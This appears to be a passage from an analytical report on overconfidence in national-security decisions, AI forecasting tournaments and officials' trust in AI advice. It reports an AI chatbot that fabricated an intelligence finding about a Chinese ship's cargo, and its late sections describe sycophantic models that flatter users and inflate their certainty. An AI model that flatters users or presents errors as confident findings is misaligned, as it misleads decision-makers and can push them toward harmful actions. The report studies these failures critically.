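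Careful procedures may help too. *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts* (Manger and van der Weide, 2025) scored 105 reports by trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces against most of the standards that the United States adopted after the intelligence failure over Iraq. The more rigorous reports were more often right about whether an event would happen, but their probabilities were only slightly more accurate. Forecasts of "50–50" tended to come from less rigorous reports. The study can't show that following the standards improved the predictions, since good analysts might both follow them more closely and forecast better.

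No one has tested any of these explanations by giving the same people both tasks. The Canadian unit may also have been unusual. Few intelligence services record numerical forecasts and let researchers score them, and those that do may already be more careful than most.

Both sets of results could be true within one government. Analysts might send a prime minister a cautious report that several people have checked, and the prime minister might then rely on a hunch. Friedman points out that senior leaders rarely use the formal methods that analysts do, and that first impressions can influence later judgement even when people have time to think. His survey did not include presidents or prime ministers, so it is only indirect evidence about them, but it does suggest that national security experience alone does not protect people from overconfidence.

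### When more information adds only confidence

A state with superior intelligence has more information than its rival, and two experiments suggest that more information can make people surer without making them more accurate. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists, the case history of a real patient in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him, each with five options, so guessing would have scored about 20 per cent. Between the first instalment and the last, their average accuracy rose only from 26 to 28 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 33 to 53 per cent.

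Paul Slovic reported a similar result in 1973 with eight experienced horse-racing handicappers. They predicted the winners of past races using first 5 pieces of information about each horse, then 10, 20 and 40. They picked the winner about 17 per cent of the time, however much information they had. But their confidence rose from 19 per cent with 5 pieces of information to more than 30 per cent with 40.

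Both experiments were small, and Slovic presented his at a finance conference instead of publishing it in a journal. Later work supports a milder version of the finding. In three studies published in 2008, Claire Tsai, Joshua Klayman and Reid Hastie asked people to make judgments using increasing amounts of information, including statistics about American football games, and found that confidence rose more than accuracy did.

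The pattern isn't universal. As news arrived during the Good Judgment Project, the volunteers' confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate. One likely reason is that the news was often useful, since an election is easier to forecast a week before the vote than six months before. The volunteers also received scores, so they could notice when they had been too sure.

Intelligence services are most at risk of overconfidence when new reports add detail but little evidence about the question a leader has asked. For example, almost 100 reports on Iraqi laboratories came from a single source, Curveball, so they all depended on his honesty.

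### Overconfident players in a war game

In 2006 the political scientist Dominic Johnson and colleagues reported an experiment that bears on whether overconfidence makes officials more likely to fight. About 200 people played a war game in pairs, each leading an imaginary country in a dispute over diamond deposits. They could negotiate, build up forces or attack. Before the game, they predicted how well they would do compared with everyone else.

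On average, players expected to do better than most other players. The most optimistic were more likely to attack without provocation and tended to do worse in the game. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often.

The players made their predictions before the game, so attacking can't have caused their optimism. But the experimenters didn't randomly assign overconfidence, so competitiveness, for example, might have made some players both more optimistic and quicker to attack. The experiment also measured how highly players rated their own abilities, not how far they trusted information about an opponent. They *overplaced* themselves, which is different from being *overprecise*, so the experiment is weak evidence about misplaced trust in intelligence.

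### Which advisers a president hears

In *Certainty and War* (2016), Robert Schub studies overprecision in real crises. He argues that certainty promotes peace only when the evidence justifies it. In standard bargaining models, a leader who is more certain about a rival can more easily choose terms the rival will accept, so certainty should lead to peace. Yet leaders have often been very certain just before negotiations failed. Schub explains this by arguing that a leader who is surer than the evidence warrants may demand too much, as in the earlier bargaining example.

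Schub expects this mistake to be more common when leaders hear little from diplomats. Military advisers mostly report on the number and location of a rival's forces and similar things, which are often visible. Diplomats specialise in the rival's politics, including how united its people are and how much they will endure. These are harder to observe, and someone who studies them is likely to know how much is uncertain. In May 1972, seven years after American combat troops arrived in Vietnam, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was still surprised that the North Vietnamese seemed able to take "unlimited losses".

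To test the theory, Schub collected about 850 declassified memos and meeting transcripts from 44 occasions between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations when the United States could have used force. In *Are You Certain?*, an early version of the work, he measured certainty by counting words from a list. Greater certainty went with a lower chance of conflict when State Department officials were heavily involved in the discussions, and with a higher chance when they were not. The difference was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

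He found a similar contrast between presidents with and without combat experience, and suggests that combat teaches people to distrust their expectations. That comparison is less convincing because only five presidents held office in the period.

In *Informing the Leader*, a larger study, Schub (2022) examined 5,404 statements by 176 people in 61 crises. He classified 475 passages by hand as military or political and trained a program to sort the rest. In tests, the program agreed with his classification 88 per cent of the time. State Department officials talked more about the rival's politics than other advisers did and expressed more uncertainty, but they were as likely as civilian defence officials to recommend the more aggressive policy.

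This last result partly answers the objection that presidents who have already decided on war keep doves out of the room. If diplomats are no more dovish than their colleagues, a president has less reason to exclude them for their policy views. A president might still exclude them for raising doubts, in which case the decision to fight would explain both their absence and the certainty of those who remained. The word counts also can't establish that the diplomats were better calibrated, because they measure how certain advisers sounded, not how often they were right.

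Schub's case studies provide some of the missing evidence. Before the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961, President Kennedy relied on the CIA, which was confident that Cubans would rise against Fidel Castro. In 2003, President Bush relied on the Pentagon, which was confident that Iraq would be stable after Saddam Hussein's removal. As he watched people in Basra react to the arrival of coalition troops, Bush reportedly asked, "why aren't they cheering?" According to Schub, the advisers whom each president had sidelined expressed more uncertainty before the fighting began, so the overconfidence was visible at the time.

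But these cases are again famous failures, and the statistical results come from one country during the Cold War. In *Wars of ignorance* (2025), Schub argues that leaders consistently silence their diplomats. Hearing from a diplomat may not be enough either, since Secretary of State Marco Rubio's reported doubts about regime change did not stop the attack on Iran in 2026.

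## How well can AI forecast what states will do?

Leaders can now consult AI as well as their advisers. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, the commentator Richard Hanania describes a December 2026 demonstration of Autocast, a tool from the forecasting platform Metaculus that gives a probability for almost any event. One question in the demonstration was whether the United States and China would go to war.

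The best AI systems now roughly match the best human forecasters in public tournaments. But those tournaments include few decisions like Sadat's in 1973 or the Iranian government's in 2026, so the results are much weaker evidence that AI can predict whether a threatened ruler will give way.

### From a question to a probability

A *language model* is an AI system that has learned to produce text by training on a large body of writing. To make it forecast, developers write a program that takes it through several steps. The user first needs a question with a clear answer. "Will Iran back down?" is too vague, but "Will at least 30 merchant ships pass through the Strait of Hormuz in one day before 1 March?" can work if the user also names the source of the count.

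The program then searches for evidence. Cassi AI's system breaks the question into smaller ones, writes search queries, collects recent material and discards anything irrelevant or out of date, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which another system was asked whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It read 16 websites in two minutes and, after five minutes, put the chance at 7 per cent. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus review of research, summarises one live test in which removing search made a system's Brier score 3.6 times worse.

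Next, the model estimates a probability. Metaculus tells its own automated forecasters, or *bots*, to first write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario in which the answer is no, and one in which it is yes. It also tells them to put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

Most successful systems repeat this process and combine the results. If five attempts give 55, 60, 62, 65 and 95 per cent, the median is 62, so the one extreme answer has little effect. Combining forecasts cancels out errors only if the attempts go wrong for different reasons, so some developers mix models from several companies. If all the models use the same false report, the median will still be wrong.

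Finally, the program adjusts the probability using past results. A common method, *Platt scaling*, converts the probability into odds, raises the odds to a power *a* and multiplies them by a constant *k*. Developers choose the values of *a* and *k* that would have worked best on earlier forecasts. If *a* is 0.5 and *k* is 1, a forecast of 90 per cent (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75 per cent (3 to 1). Mandel and Barnes used the same formula, with *k* equal to 1 and *a* above 1, to correct the forecasts of their underconfident Canadian analysts.

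Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of Metaculus's bots by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, so their original probabilities were measurably miscalibrated. But a correction fitted to ordinary questions will help in a crisis only if the system makes the same kind of error there.

### Scoring forecasts fairly

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that the Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecast of 70 per cent has an expected score of 0.21. Exaggerating to 90 per cent or retreating to 50 per cent worsens the expected score to 0.25.

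A fair test also needs questions whose answers the model can't access. Training data that runs to the end of 2025 may include the outcomes of events in 2024, and telling the model to ignore them doesn't work. One study cited in *AI forecasting in 2026* found a 52 per cent gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend not to know the outcome. Search can also reveal the answer, for example through an article with the wrong date.

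These problems have undermined some impressive results. In one test on 177 past questions, an AI system scored 0.0934 after Platt scaling, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. The result did not replicate on a different set of questions. The scaling was also applied only to the system's forecasts, and without it the system would have scored worse than the crowd.

The most reliable tests collect forecasts about the future and wait for the outcomes. This excludes most of the useful historical cases. Nobody can fairly test a current model on the German attack of 1941 or the Egyptian attack of 1973, because its training data covers both. Even on recent events, a model with newer training data has more background information. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, acknowledges that it can't rule out such an advantage in its own comparison of models.

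### The standings in late 2026

ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. Half of each entrant's overall score comes from *dataset questions*, which a program generates from regularly updated statistics such as share prices. The other half comes from *market questions*, which the institute takes from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

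The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported that superforecasters led in October 2025 with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. By July 2026 the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from the superforecasters. The leading AI system, Cassi's, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which had been the humans' stronger area.

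In September 2026 the columnist Tim Harford reported that superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best specialised AI scored 68.8, on a scale where 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect. Ordinary people scored 62.8, and language models without special adaptation scored just over 61. A score of 68.9 is equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097, if the scale is 1 minus the square root of the Brier score, multiplied by 100.

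The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the current AI systems have answered different ones, so comparing them depends on the adjustment for question difficulty. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's code, finds that the superforecasters' result is based on 521 dataset questions and only 57 market questions, although the two types count equally. The institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned to test superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

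Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, raises two more objections in *Not So Fast*. The first is that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally do better in teams. The second is that AI systems may be copying the crowd, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given.

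The second objection is weaker for the newest systems. ForecastBench compares each forecaster's squared error with that of the market price, so copying the price earns no advantage. *The copier line* reports that the superforecasters' average error was about 0.017 lower than the market's. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, so it probably added information beyond the market price, though the samples are small.

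Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which bots and ten of its Pro Forecasters answer the same questions over the same period. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better. The bot team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 but only −1.25 in spring 2026, on 99 shared questions. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the spring result ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team may have had a small lead.

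The gap was smaller still in the following season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, statistically indistinguishable from a tie. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding weaker forecasters made the combined forecast much worse. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, down from nine of the ten in spring.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Its developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours on it. The competition had hundreds of entrants, but they weren't necessarily the world's best human forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes recent tournament successes as closer to "exhibition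 results" than to strict head-to-head contests. Its author works with an AI forecasting company.

| Test | Result | Questions compared | How far it covers geopolitics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, September 2026 | Best AI 68.8, superforecasters 68.9 | 578 for the superforecasters; newer ones for AI | Includes conflict statistics and some market questions |
| Metaculus bots against Pros, spring 2026 | Bots 1.25 points behind | The same 99 for both teams | One of 17 subject categories |
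| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | AIs first, second and fifth | The same set for all entrants | Mixed subjects, such as oil prices and data-centre laws |

None of these headline results is a score for geopolitics alone. ForecastBench draws on ACLED, a database of political violence. But forecasters can use years of monthly data to judge whether a country will see more violence than usual next month, and they have no comparable record for judging whether its president will accept an ultimatum. Metaculus divided its spring results by type of question, not by subject. The bots did slightly worse than the Pros on yes-or-no questions (−2.51), which would include whether a target will yield, and better on numerical ones (3.47), though Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

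### Scarce data and individual decisions

*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) examined how AI might help governments anticipate coups, attacks and other shocks. The report, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, concluded that no AI system could reliably predict where and when such events would happen. It came out in April 2025, before AI matched superforecasters, so its conclusion may now be too pessimistic about ordinary political questions, but the two main obstacles it identified remain.

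The first is a shortage of data. Weather forecasters have abundant records, and even a rare cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms that they understand well. Wars and coups have far fewer precedents, and their causes vary more. Most of the datasets that Balakrishnan and colleagues examined contained dozens or hundreds of cases at most, while researchers would ideally have tens of thousands. Governments also collect little systematic data on what keeps tense situations from turning violent.

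A language model partly avoids this shortage because it can learn about war and diplomacy from histories, speeches and news reports that no one has organised into a dataset. But learning from them doesn't provide more cases for testing its forecasts.

The second obstacle is that individuals are hard to predict. A leader may act on impulse, deceive everyone or listen to an adviser outsiders have never noticed. According to the report, such decisions are hard to anticipate even with high-quality classified intelligence. Sometimes the decisive person isn't a leader, as when a fruit seller in Tunisia triggered the Arab Spring by setting himself on fire.

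The report compares the task to forecasting a forest fire. An AI system might measure how much dry wood has accumulated and predict where a fire would spread, without knowing when someone will strike the match. The report therefore recommends using AI to track the conditions that make conflict more likely and to work out the possible consequences of a shock immediately after it happens. The systems it reviewed produced risk scores for countries years ahead, but predicted where particular events would happen only days or weeks ahead.

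Even an accurate risk score may be of little use. If a model predicts that Denmark will be more stable than Niger over the next two years, most policymakers will already expect that. A tournament with many such questions would reward forecasters for getting obvious cases right.

Tournaments also favour forecasters who expect little to change, because that is usually correct. The Israeli officers who saw troop movements and concluded that they were exercises reasoned in much the same way. A bot with Metaculus's instructions might have given the evidence more weight than they did, or it might have given an attack a low probability because it also expected little to change. We can't tell which from its average score on other questions.

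### Ten crises among a thousand questions

Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 ordinary questions, gives each preferred answer a 90 per cent chance of being right, and is right 900 times. It is perfectly calibrated on these questions, with a Brier score of 0.09. In each of ten crises, it also gives a 90 per cent chance that the rival will back down, but only five rivals do.

| | Forecasts | Stated chance | Correct | Brier score |
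|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| Crises | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.410 |
| All questions | 1,010 | 90% | 89.6% | 0.093 |

The system did much worse on the crises than someone who answered "50 per cent" every time, but this barely changes its overall record. Luck could easily change the proportion of correct answers by a percentage point, and the crises lowered it by less than half a point. A leader who trusts the overall record will be overconfident by 40 points in a crisis. With the 60 per cent threshold from the earlier bargaining example, this leader would make the larger demand all ten times and face five wars.

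Scoring the crises separately would reveal such a large error, since a well-calibrated forecaster would get five or fewer right in only about one of every 600 sets of ten. A smaller error could go unnoticed. If seven of the ten rivals had backed down, the result would look like bad luck, because a well-calibrated forecaster would do at least that badly in about one of every 14 sets.

If a system gives its forecasts an 80 per cent chance but is right only 60 per cent of the time, it would take about 36 crises to show this with reasonable confidence. The database that Sechser uses records about two and a half coercive episodes a year, so 36 would take about 14 years. Developers replace their models much more often than that, so much of the record would come from systems no longer in use.

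According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI would advance, despite their good records elsewhere. In summer 2026, for instance, they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, that year. They may rely on past rates of change, which work well for forecasting most subjects but not AI. Or the failed forecasts may all reflect a single surprise about AI progress. Forecasts of ten crises could likewise all fail because of a single surprise, especially if the crises involve the same rival.

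### Forecasting the effect of a threat

A leader considering a threat needs a conditional forecast, a prediction of what will happen if the state makes the threat. Most tournament questions are not conditional. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. In late 2026, experts at the institute thought AI was improving on such questions but still behind the top superforecasters, and they were preparing a new test.

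Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a leader about what a threat would achieve. Suppose that 50 of 100 rivals are soft and 50 are hard. An ultimatum raises a soft rival's chance of giving way from 70 to 80 per cent, and a hard rival's from 10 to 20 per cent. If governments mostly threaten rivals that look weak, they might send ultimatums to 40 of the soft rivals and 10 of the hard ones.

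Of the 50 rivals that receive an ultimatum, 34 (68 per cent) will give way, compared with 11 (22 per cent) of the 50 that receive none. A forecaster who learned from these cases would be right that rivals give way far more often after an ultimatum. But most of the 46-point difference arises because governments chose weaker targets, and the ultimatum itself adds only 10 points. A leader who relied on this forecast when facing a hard rival could therefore expect a 68 per cent chance of success when the true chance is 20 per cent.

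AI might help with this problem by estimating the result separately for many combinations of circumstances, which would be too much work for people. At least one company tries something like this, though Astral Codex Ten knows of no study that shows how well it works. To test causal forecasts, the institute uses Freeciv, a computer strategy game that researchers can reload and replay after changing one decision. They can then compare the outcomes, which isn't possible with historical events, but a system that predicts the game well may still misjudge a real government. A real rival may also change its behaviour if it learns the forecast.

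### What machines could do better

Some failures in earlier crises came from pressures that an AI system doesn't face. Golikov had reason to fear contradicting Stalin, and an Israeli official who called for another alert in October 1973 risked a second false alarm within months. An AI system has no job to lose, but its developers or users could still shape its answers to suit their own interests. A government that kept the original forecasts could check for this later.

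AI forecasts are also cheap and quick enough to repeat often. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes, according to the Hindustan Times. An agency could update its forecasts every day for every country it watches, including those its analysts rarely have time to study. Telling the Future describes a system that read Amharic election results from Ethiopia to answer one tournament question. The British government has already used the forecasting company Mantic, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

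An agency could run an AI system repeatedly on the same forecast, which would allow checks that are nearly impossible with people. An analyst who has read Curveball's reports can't forget them, but the agency could run the system with and without those reports and measure how much the estimate depended on them. It could also ask the system how likely a rival is to yield and, in a separate run, how likely the rival is to refuse. If the two probabilities add up to 110 per cent, as they did on average in Friedman's paired surveys of officials, the agency has found a bias without waiting for the crisis to end. Neither check would show that the forecast was accurate, because a system can give consistent answers that are wrong.

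Agencies could build a more relevant record of an AI system's accuracy by asking it about government actions that are more common than wars, such as recalling diplomats, calling up reservists, closing airspace and letting deadlines pass. The system could make hundreds of these forecasts a year, and agencies could score them separately from forecasts about elections or share prices. Good results would be a reason to take its warnings more seriously, though a ruler who has called up his reserves may not yet have decided whether to fight.

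## Do officials trust AI advice too much?

Officials may trust an AI system more or less than its record justifies. *Automation bias* means accepting a machine's advice when other evidence should have led one to reject it. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite error, rejecting machine advice that is better than one's own judgement. A government can suffer from both if some officials approve whatever the system produces while others ignore it.

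Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two forms of automation bias. Users make errors of *commission* when they act on wrong advice, and errors of *omission* when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Israeli leaders made a similar mistake in October 1973, when silence from their listening devices reassured them although the devices were switched off.

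Algorithm aversion can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, went by their own mistaken judgement.

People also seem less forgiving of a machine's mistakes than of a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants watch a statistical model make forecasts before they chose whether to rely on it or on a person. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person.

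### Nine thousand people and an aircraft

Few researchers had tested automation bias on military tasks before Horowitz and Kahn published *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* in 2024. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they played ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

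In most rounds, participants gave a first answer, received advice and could then change it. The advice came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and the adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right.

In the survey, people with the least AI background were slightly averse to AI advice, those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. If individuals change in the same way as they learn, a short introductory course could make officials too trusting before further training made them careful. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show how anyone's trust would change.

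### The West Point comparison

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the test. They compared these cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. After adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

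Cadets also responded more sensibly to what they knew about the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in testing, and whether it was a person or a machine made little difference. The public group barely responded to either fact. Cadets were more excited about AI than the public but less convinced that it was more accurate than people. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be one reason.

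Part of the difference could come from skill. In the practice rounds the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, hardly better than tossing a coin. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow a well-tested adviser, even if the advice proves wrong. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this effect, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. Timing could also matter, since the public took the survey in 2022, before AI chatbots came into wide use.

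The study's finding on algorithm aversion is less secure. The study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But these "rejections" seem to include people who already agreed with the advice and so had no reason to change their answer. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 rounds would have included it. The comparison used 516 rounds, whereas a comparison of disagreements alone should have used far fewer. The true rate of aversion may therefore be lower, and could differ between the two groups.

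The test is also a poor guide to how officials would treat a forecast. A cadet can look at the wing again to check the advice, but an official told that a foreign ruler will back down has nothing comparable to check. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their measure of automation bias because participants could not verify the advice in them, but those rounds are closer to a strategic forecast.

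### Better machines and orders from above

More accurate systems may make automation bias worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a system makes ten mistakes in 100 reports, and an analyst who expects mistakes catches eight. A better system makes only four, but the analyst has stopped looking closely and catches one, so three mistakes get through instead of two.

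Kahn and colleagues warn that an organisation's standing procedures can also call for more trust in an AI system than its accuracy warrants. An officer who then follows the system's bad advice may be obeying orders rather than showing bias. Training individual officers would not solve that problem.

Oversight of AI at the top of the US military seems weak. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each involved in one of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, and without monitoring an organisation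 can't tell users how far to trust a system. The office that helps teach staff about the principles was allowed to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and none of this shows that commanders ordered anyone to trust a system too much.

### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September 2026, described how a chatbot's mistake had nearly led to a confrontation with China. According to the article, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

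An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, a summary of CNN's account. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which the military distributed. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials examined the intelligence more closely and found the error.

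| Step | A check that could have caught the error | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot identifies the cargo | The analyst compares the answer with the manifest and other evidence | The analyst did not notice the mistake |
| AI turns the answer into a standard report | A reviewer asks how the analyst reached the conclusion | The report went out; any review failed to stop it |
| Commanders receive the report | They ask for the underlying evidence before committing forces | They treated it as accurate and prepared to board |
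| Forces are about to act | Officials re-examine the intelligence | They discovered the use of AI and the error, and stopped the operation |

The last check caught the mistake, but very late. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that the analyst's report was formatted like any other. Officials learned how the analyst had produced it only when they looked again, so the commanders probably did not know they were relying on a chatbot. Automation bias may describe the analyst's mistake, but the commanders trusted what looked like ordinary intelligence. Training them to be wary of AI would have helped only if the report had disclosed that the analyst used it.

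Accounts differ on how the chatbot got its information. Israel National News says the chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst supplied both. An analyst who had selected the intercepts could have checked the answer against them, but might not have known what the answer was based on if the system had found them. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says nobody has disclosed which verification procedures the military applied before the report reached the people preparing the operation.

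Commanders could also have asked how often such an alarm would be correct. Suppose that one in 1,000 ships that analysts ask about is carrying nuclear components, and that the chatbot flags every such ship but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It will flag about 11 of every 1,000 ships, and about ten of those will be harmless, even though it is right about 99 per cent of all the ships.

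This account relies entirely on unnamed sources. Four people told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship, and two said that armed personnel were preparing to board. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one person's opinion. CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. Many other outlets repeated the story, but their articles add little support because they all depend on CNN.

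The Pentagon has not confirmed or denied the incident. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* quotes a defence official who declined to discuss specific intelligence reports but said the department was committed to "rigorous verification". Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that three Democratic senators then called for inspectors general to investigate. It adds that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened.

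CNN's sources thought the problem was wider than one analyst. Some said AI was putting analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, and several said younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*. The West Point study can't confirm the claim about age, because it compared young cadets with young civilians, not older officers.

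### How doubt gets lost on the way to a leader

An AI answer can lose its uncertainty at several points before it reaches a leader, beginning with the model's training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that common tests reward models for guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that is only 20 per cent sure will score better on average by guessing. The Brier score avoids this problem because a model gets its best expected score by reporting how confident it actually is.

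Fluent prose makes an AI's answer more convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people a language model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's judgements became better calibrated.

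A standard format can make a report seem more reliable than its evidence justifies. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that the analyst used a format that military decision-makers are used to trusting. Their trust is reasonable if the format normally means that a trained analyst has weighed the sources, but AI can produce the same headings and phrases without anyone doing that work. The evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect of fluent prose, because it comes from a single incident and not from an experiment.

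Summaries can drop the caveats that remain. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten language models. The models often turned a limited finding about the people in a study into a general claim. Their summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain such claims. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse. The study covered scientific texts, and newer models may do better, but intelligence reports contain the same kind of qualifications, such as "according to a single source".

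Small losses add up when a report is summarised several times. If each summary has an 80 per cent chance of keeping a caveat, the caveat has only about a 41 per cent chance of surviving four summaries. People drop caveats too, as they did in the public version of the 2002 estimate on Iraq.

### When the machine agrees with its user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with its user or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. One cause is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like answers that support their views. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

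*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. After briefly discussing political issues with a chatbot that agreed with them, participants held more extreme views and were more certain of them. A chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the chatbot that agreed with them and considered it unbiased, but thought the one that disagreed was highly biased.

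*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found something similar with personal disputes. The 11 models tested endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. Participants who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were in the right, and trusted the model more. Neither study involved officials or secret intelligence, so the effect in government could be weaker, especially where colleagues review the result.

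A leader who takes such agreement for independent advice can become badly overconfident. Suppose a leader is 60 per cent sure that a rival will yield. An AI system agrees 90 per cent of the time when the leader is right, but 70 per cent when the leader is wrong. Its agreement should raise the leader's confidence only to 66 per cent. If the leader thinks the system would agree with a mistaken view only 10 per cent of the time, the leader will become 93 per cent sure. Golikov's reports had a similar effect on Stalin.

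Several agencies can also reach the same wrong conclusion by using the same model. Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an opinion piece whose author fears that the CIA, the State Department and others will rely on models built from overlapping data, and that their agreement will look like corroboration. The author also imagines an AI system combining the conflicting estimates that President Obama received about bin Laden in 2011 into a single figure of 63.7 per cent. That figure would hide how far the advisers disagreed and why, which is a reason to report the individual estimates alongside it.

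### Showing leaders what the machine does not know

In 2024 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*. The study was commissioned by GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers. It used the term *AI-enriched intelligence* for assessments that draw on AI output. It found that AI could help analysts search and make sense of large amounts of data, but that it also added to the uncertainty already present in intelligence and made the limits of an assessment harder to explain.

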